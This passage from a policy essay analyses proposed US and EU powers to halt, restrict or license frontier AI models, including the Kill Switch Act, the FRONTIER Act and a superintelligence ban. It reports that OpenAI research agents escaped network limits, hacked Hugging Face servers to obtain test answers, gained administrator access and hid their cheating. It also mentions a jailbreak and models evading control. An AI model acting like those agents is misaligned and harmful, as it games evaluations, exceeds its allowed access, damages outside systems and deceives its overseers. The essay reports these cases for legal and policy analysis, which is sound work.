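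The bill also may not cover the research model. If the thresholds apply to each model separately, the bill does not cover this one, because OpenAI had not offered it to anyone or earned anything from it. If they apply to the whole company, OpenAI qualifies through its other products, and the research model counts if the computing used for it cost more than $100 million. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that used all its models only in-house would fall outside the bill on either reading, unless the secretary changed the definition by rule.

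Even if the bill had covered the breach, the government would probably have heard about it too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on June 27, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. If the fifteen-day reporting period had started then, the report would have been due on July 12, one day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the period had started only on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, the report would have been due on August 4.

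A 24-hour reporting deadline would have given officials about two weeks' warning, but only if OpenAI had recognized what it was seeing. In late May, a team there had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed testing after repairs. A reporting duty works only if companies can recognize a reportable event, so the statute would also need to set monitoring standards.

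### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, including one that is never released. The power covers any developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the risk by giving someone help that is not publicly available in making a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Because an impending risk is enough, the secretary could stop a model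 that was helping a terrorist make such a weapon before anyone died.

This trigger has no exclusion for testing, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. The harm requirement would have been harder to meet, because the secretary would have had to conclude that agents trying to get the answers to a test could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage. That conclusion would have been easier to defend after July 12, when the agents were gaining administrator-level access across several Hugging Face systems.

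The procedure is much stricter than the Kill Switch Act's. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the secretary may not issue another on the same facts, which would rule out what the Interior Department did in 2010 when it reissued its drilling halt. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons, and lasts 90 days.

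Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Anthropic had no such conditions to work from in June. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

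The summary adds that no federal official could restrict a frontier model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would make it harder to use an old statute for that purpose, but a president could still describe an export restriction as a measure against foreign spying and claim that the clause didn't apply.

The main weakness is that the secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, without limit, by making a new finding. A halt could last 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding, and Congress would never have to vote. The long record of national emergencies suggests that an official who can renew an order alone will often do so. Requiring new written findings is a better check than the short notice that extends an emergency, but the same person still decides. The power itself may also have no expiry date. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the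 Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that two main sections of an earlier draft would have expired after three years, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such date.

Neither bill requires the official ordering a halt to weigh the disruption it would cause. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary limit an order to particular people or uses, so hospitals could keep their access, but it doesn't specify when they should.

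### State laws

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives an official the power to order a model stopped, which is consistent with Perez's finding. Both make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and both rely on civil penalties. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The bill differs from the other two mainly in requiring audits by outside firms.

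As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It does not mention halt orders, so a state could arguably still authorize its officials to issue them. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California, that state might in practice cut off a model for users everywhere by ordering a halt, even though only Californians' representatives had voted for the power.

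### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

The word "request" is misleading because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power as one to "require" action. The maximum fine is generally 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. The Kill Switch Act's highest fine would take 75 days to reach that amount.

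The conditions for withdrawal and recall are loose. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if a formal evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal and recall is subject only to the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Because European law requires official measures to be proportionate, a court would probably expect strong evidence before a recall, though the article does not require it.

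Europe's system also isn't designed for action within hours. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they aren't enough. Wilson Sonsini expects the discussions to continue and perhaps intensify (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Article 93 lets the Commission request a measure without first holding a formal dialogue, but it contains no emergency procedure or deadlines.

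If a provider offers during a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement with the American government was similar, but no statute provided for it. The Commission's power applies to models on the market, so it would probably not cover a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
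|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Models used only in-house | Doubtful | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Time limit on an order | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable without limit | None |
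| Notice to the legislature | Report with no deadline | Copy within 3 days | None in the article |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and criminal liability for willful violations | Generally 3% of annual turnover |

### Proposed safeguards and objections to them

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models. It wants Congress to combine that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It calls both House bills "early attempts". Its safeguards would apply "regardless of the authority used", so an official could not avoid them by relying on an export law. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower because it depends on the stated reason for the restriction.

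If the government published the details of a jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, attackers could use them. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary black out such details when publishing a final order if the secretary explains why. But a secretary with weak evidence could hide it the same way, so someone outside the department needs to see the full order. Under the bill, congressional committees receive the full version, with a classified annex if necessary.

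A congressional override sounds stronger than it is, since after *Chadha* the president could veto it. Automatic expiry would give legislators more control.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, is more concerned about developers and their customers. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set timelines and an appeal. She compares an AI jailbreak to an ordinary software flaw, which researchers usually report privately so that the company can repair it before anyone publishes it. If the repair failed, the government would escalate in steps, perhaps by restricting the dangerous function or limiting the model to approved users. Mythos 5 came back under such an arrangement, which she takes as proof that narrower remedies were available from the start.

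Giving a developer time to fix a problem works well for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but badly for an attack in progress. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers three days later, so a week's notice would have been far too long. Maldonado makes an exception for a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", so in practice the dispute is over who decides that a risk is credible, and on how much evidence. A statute could reduce the conflict by allowing an immediate halt of a few days, during which the developer could respond. The FRONTIER Act does something similar when the secretary issues a provisional order without notice.

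Graded remedies depend on which controls the developer has built, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown showed. The Kill Switch Act would help because it requires developers to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. These controls would be less useful against a model that was evading its developer, because they depend on the developer still being able to control the model.

Maldonado also wants the government to show that a dangerous ability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American one. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, a halt harms customers without making anyone safer. But a strict version of this rule would let every developer argue that its competitors offer the same ability, and the halt power would weaken each time someone published a capable model. Ease of use matters too, since a popular service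 may give an ability to people who would never install a model themselves. A more sensible rule would make availability elsewhere one of the factors the official must address in writing.

She expects customers to respond to sudden shutdowns by splitting their work among several suppliers and building backups, which she calls "a real tax on productivity". But backups also reduce the harm from a halt, and a hospital needs them anyway because a model can fail without a government order. Her argument is stronger for foreign customers, who may switch to Chinese models that no American official can recall.

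### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law. The House has recorded only an introduced version of the Kill Switch Act, which was still with the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of a new Congress in January. He will then become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post, which should help him if he has to reintroduce the bill.

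The FRONTIER Act was before the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave it qualified support in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), while the group's president endorsed the Kill Switch Act. After the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

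The two camps disagreed mainly over state law. Lieu opposes any federal standard that stops states from going further, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop them on several subjects. On November 19 Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, published an outline of a revision that would keep more protective state laws and displace weaker ones. She had not released the text by late November. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

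## Licensing and bans that require permission first

An official with the power to halt a model has to act before it does serious harm. Under licensing, no new model reaches the public until officials approve it, even if they are undecided or short of staff. Licensing also usually puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who has to show that its product is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary of commerce must justify an order at a hearing.

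Requiring permission first delays every model, including the harmless ones. If a new model would bring its users $10 million in benefits a day, a 90-day review costs them $900 million. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the review is worth that cost only if it lowers the chance of a disaster by at least 0.9 percentage points. A review may lower the risk that much for a model with new abilities in biology, but is unlikely to for a minor update.

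Delay also gives officials the kind of bargaining power Lutnick had over Anthropic in June, and a licensing authority can use that power without issuing an order.

A license requirement protects the public only from harms that occur after the step it covers. OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so requiring a license only for release would not have prevented the attack. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers requiring permission before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it lets customers use the model over the internet. American nuclear law similarly requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it.

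### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require permission for advanced AI and prohibit some systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the full text is on Sanders's website. MeriTalk, a news site, dated the introduction to September 3, but the press release Sanders's office issued that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "forthcoming legislation".

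Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had earlier used a wider definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Models already on sale come much closer to meeting the earlier definition than the bill's.

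Even the narrower wording leaves unclear which people a system should be compared with. A model might outperform an average adult at most written work and still do worse than the best specialist in each field. The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could do it. Officials would have to infer that ability from lesser ones.

Casar pointed to the bill's list of abilities called "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems that display them. If deception alone were enough, the ban could reach models that exist now. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)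 notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, an approach that would leave officials more room for judgment than a ban.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Although Congress would decide when the pause started, the executive would largely decide when it ended. A president could shorten it by filling the department quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The Senate might also prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

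Any pause on development needs an exception for repairs, since Anthropic had to train a new filter to fix the jailbreak in Fable 5.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A board of experts would advise the department, which would make the decisions.

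People who violated the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties solve a problem with the Kill Switch Act, whose fines the largest developers could afford. But the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal statute to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and the harsher the penalty, the clearer the statute has to be. A developer may not know whether a model beats people at most tasks until after training it.

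The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

### A moratorium that only a new law can end

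Sanders had used a different design in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress expressly ended the moratorium by law. Agencies could therefore neither lift it by declaring that the danger had passed nor prolong it by writing rules slowly.

Under the bill, the later law should, among other things, require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and give communities the right to reject a data center. But one Congress can't bind the next, so legislators could end the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. The conditions would mainly create political pressure, because members who ignored them would have to explain why.

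Ending the moratorium could still be difficult because the new law would have to survive a filibuster and a possible veto, just as a law canceling a halt order would. The decision would belong to Congress, but a minority of members could keep the moratorium in place after most had changed their minds.

The moratorium is also a poor way to stop a dangerous model, because a developer could still train its next system in existing data centers. Congress would decide when construction resumed, but the approval system the bill requires would give officials very broad discretion. They would have to ensure that products were "safe and effective" and did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Each of those aims could justify refusing a different model, and the bill doesn't rank them.

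### Evaluating a model and refusing it

A requirement to test a model before release is licensing only if someone can refuse the release. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, published on June 2, 2026, would require CAISI, the federal testing office, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI lacked the capacity to finish its evaluations on time, models could therefore be released without a completed evaluation.

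Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the office can evaluate 12. If no model may be released without an evaluation, the backlog grows by eight models a year. If a missed deadline lets the developer release the model, about eight models a year will eventually reach the public without a finished evaluation. Cutting the office's budget would hurt developers under the first rule and help them under the second.

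American drug law once used the more permissive rule. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. The rule worked in this case because Kelsey persisted, and a busier or more timid reviewer might have let the deadline pass. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

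S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, takes an intermediate approach. It would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system until the developer had met its duties under the bill, which include giving the government information about the system. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. This would stop a developer from hiding evidence, but permission would depend on whether the developer had met those duties, not on how alarming the evidence was.

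The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on audits and reports. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organization to assess their safety measures. The government would license these verifiers but not the models themselves. Each developer would still decide whether to release a model, and could publish the required risk report the same day.

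The secretary of commerce could block a release under the FRONTIER Act, but only in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The secretary could then issue one of the bill's temporary orders, even against an unreleased model, but the developer could proceed if the secretary did nothing.

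The bill also leaves verifiers with a large moral choice. The text before the U.S. Congress treats safety measures as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected harm is $30 billion, and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much. Congress would not have specified how many deaths a given economic benefit could justify, or whether a 1 percent chance of such a disaster is tolerable at all.

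### When a license restrains speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws or orders that block speech in advance. Whether licensing an AI model is a prior restraint depends on which parts of the model, if any, count as speech.

The closest precedent involved an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish the source code and discuss it with other academics, but export law required a license. Federal courts in California sided with him in the 1990s because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts.

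Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, since engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read as an argument. They think it probably also protects what people write with a model's help. This complicates licensing, because a law that keeps a model off the market also prevents people from writing with it. They still think courts would probably allow a well-designed approval system, even if it restricted some speech.

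The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which struck down a state's system for approving films. Under the ruling, a censor must either issue the license or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. A statute that let an AI department delay a decision on an application indefinitely would fail this test.

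The Court was less demanding in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks. Because the city's rules did not depend on what people planned to say, officials didn't have to go to court each time they refused a permit. The rules still had to set clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court.

An AI license that depends on whether a model can copy itself to an outside server looks more like the park permit, while one that depends on what the model writes about an election looks more like film censorship. Abilities such as deception fall in between, since a model can deceive through a false report to its operator or a persuasive political message. A statute would be safer if it specified the harmful conduct, such as misleading the people who monitor the model.

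A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A pause on "development" should therefore cover training runs but not academic papers about how to train a model.

Due process matters most once a developer has something to lose. A company has a weak claim to a license if an official has discretion over whether to grant it, a stronger claim if it has passed every test in the statute, and the strongest claim if its licensed model is already in use. Mark and Scher consider the legal risk small but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

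Officials can sometimes suspend a license before holding a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court considered New York's 15-day suspension of a harness-racing trainer whose horse had tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him first, but held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. By similar reasoning, an AI regulator could suspend a licensed model at once, as long as the developer soon had a chance to contest the evidence.

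These protections take time, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Under a license requirement, a slow decision keeps a possibly dangerous model off the market. But if the department is slow to update its safety rules, it may have to approve a model that passes last year's tests but has an ability nobody thought to test for.

### Amodei's proposal and the danger of favoritism

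On June 10, 2026, two days before the government cut off Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to refuse deployment of AI models. His essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accompanied a framework from Anthropic. Khan summarizes the proposal as testing modeled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

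This would close the gap in OpenAI's plan, which would allow a model to go on sale even if it failed its evaluation. A power to reverse a deployment also matters because tests miss problems, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX showed.

A compulsory test would also restrain competitors. A developer that voluntarily holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. The findings in Sanders's data center bill quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too. A domestic license can't bind other countries, but it can keep a careful American developer from losing business to less careful domestic competitors.

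Established companies may also benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete. Amodei's tests could have the same effect. A statute could reduce this advantage for established companies by charging fees in proportion to revenue and applying the tests only to models with dangerous abilities.

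Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to approval systems in general. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects them to lead to political favoritism and to regulators who serve the companies they oversee. He believes the FDA has sometimes punished drugs for political reasons, and he argues that an AI regulator would probably do the same to companies the government disliked. He thinks the danger is especially high for AI because people use it to create speech.

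Londoño's main evidence from AI is the government's treatment of Anthropic, which is better evidence against secret standards than against licensing. He recognizes this and, though he dislikes formal approval, thinks it would be better than the current informal arrangement, because officials would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks and developers could contest them. He wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

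Favoritism is a greater danger under licensing in one respect, because an official can punish a company just by delaying its application, whereas a halt order has to be issued in a form that others can read. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss a department head who refused to delay an application. A statute could make this harder by requiring the department to take applications in order, publish the date of each step and explain every delay. If the department missed its deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision within days. This would protect the developer better than an open-ended wait, and the public better than allowing release automatically once the deadline passed.

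### How much of the choice stays with the legislature

Each design leaves a different decision with Congress:

| Design | If officials do nothing | Who can let the activity go ahead | What Congress decides itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction stays banned | Congress, by passing a law | Whether construction resumes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | Superintelligence stays banned | Congress, by passing a law | Whether anyone may build it |
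| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause and charters | The pause continues, and later models wait for approval | The new department | That advanced AI needs permission |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer may release | The developer, unless the secretary issues an emergency order | Which harms count as catastrophic |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developer may release after the deadline | The developer | That the government should evaluate the model |

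Amodei's proposal could go in different rows depending on the details. Congress would make most of the value choice if it wrote the tests and the passing scores, but it would leave that choice to an agency if it told the agency to block "unsafe" models.

The legislature keeps the most control when only a new law can lift a prohibition. Both the data center moratorium and the permanent ban on superintelligence work this way. The superintelligence ban serves this purpose better because it addresses the decision itself, while the moratorium restricts buildings in the hope of influencing that decision. But if the law defined superintelligence vaguely, officials would decide much of what the ban covered. Legislators would keep more control by banning specific abilities and naming the tests for them.

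The same approach can make licensing more democratic. The statute could require the department to approve any model that passes the listed tests and refuse any that fails. The official would then have about as little discretion as under a mandated halt. The tests would miss dangers that legislators hadn't foreseen, so the government would still need a short-term power to halt a model after approving it.

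A permanent ban on superintelligence lets the Congress that passes it decide for later ones, which may find it hard to reverse. This is less troubling than being unable to undo a release, since a future Congress can still permit a technology that nobody has built. But the ban could also deprive people of medicines and other benefits for years after most of them wanted it lifted. An ordinary sunset would be risky, because a deadlocked Congress could let the ban expire by accident. Congress could instead keep the ban in force by default and guarantee a vote in every two-year term on whether to lift it.
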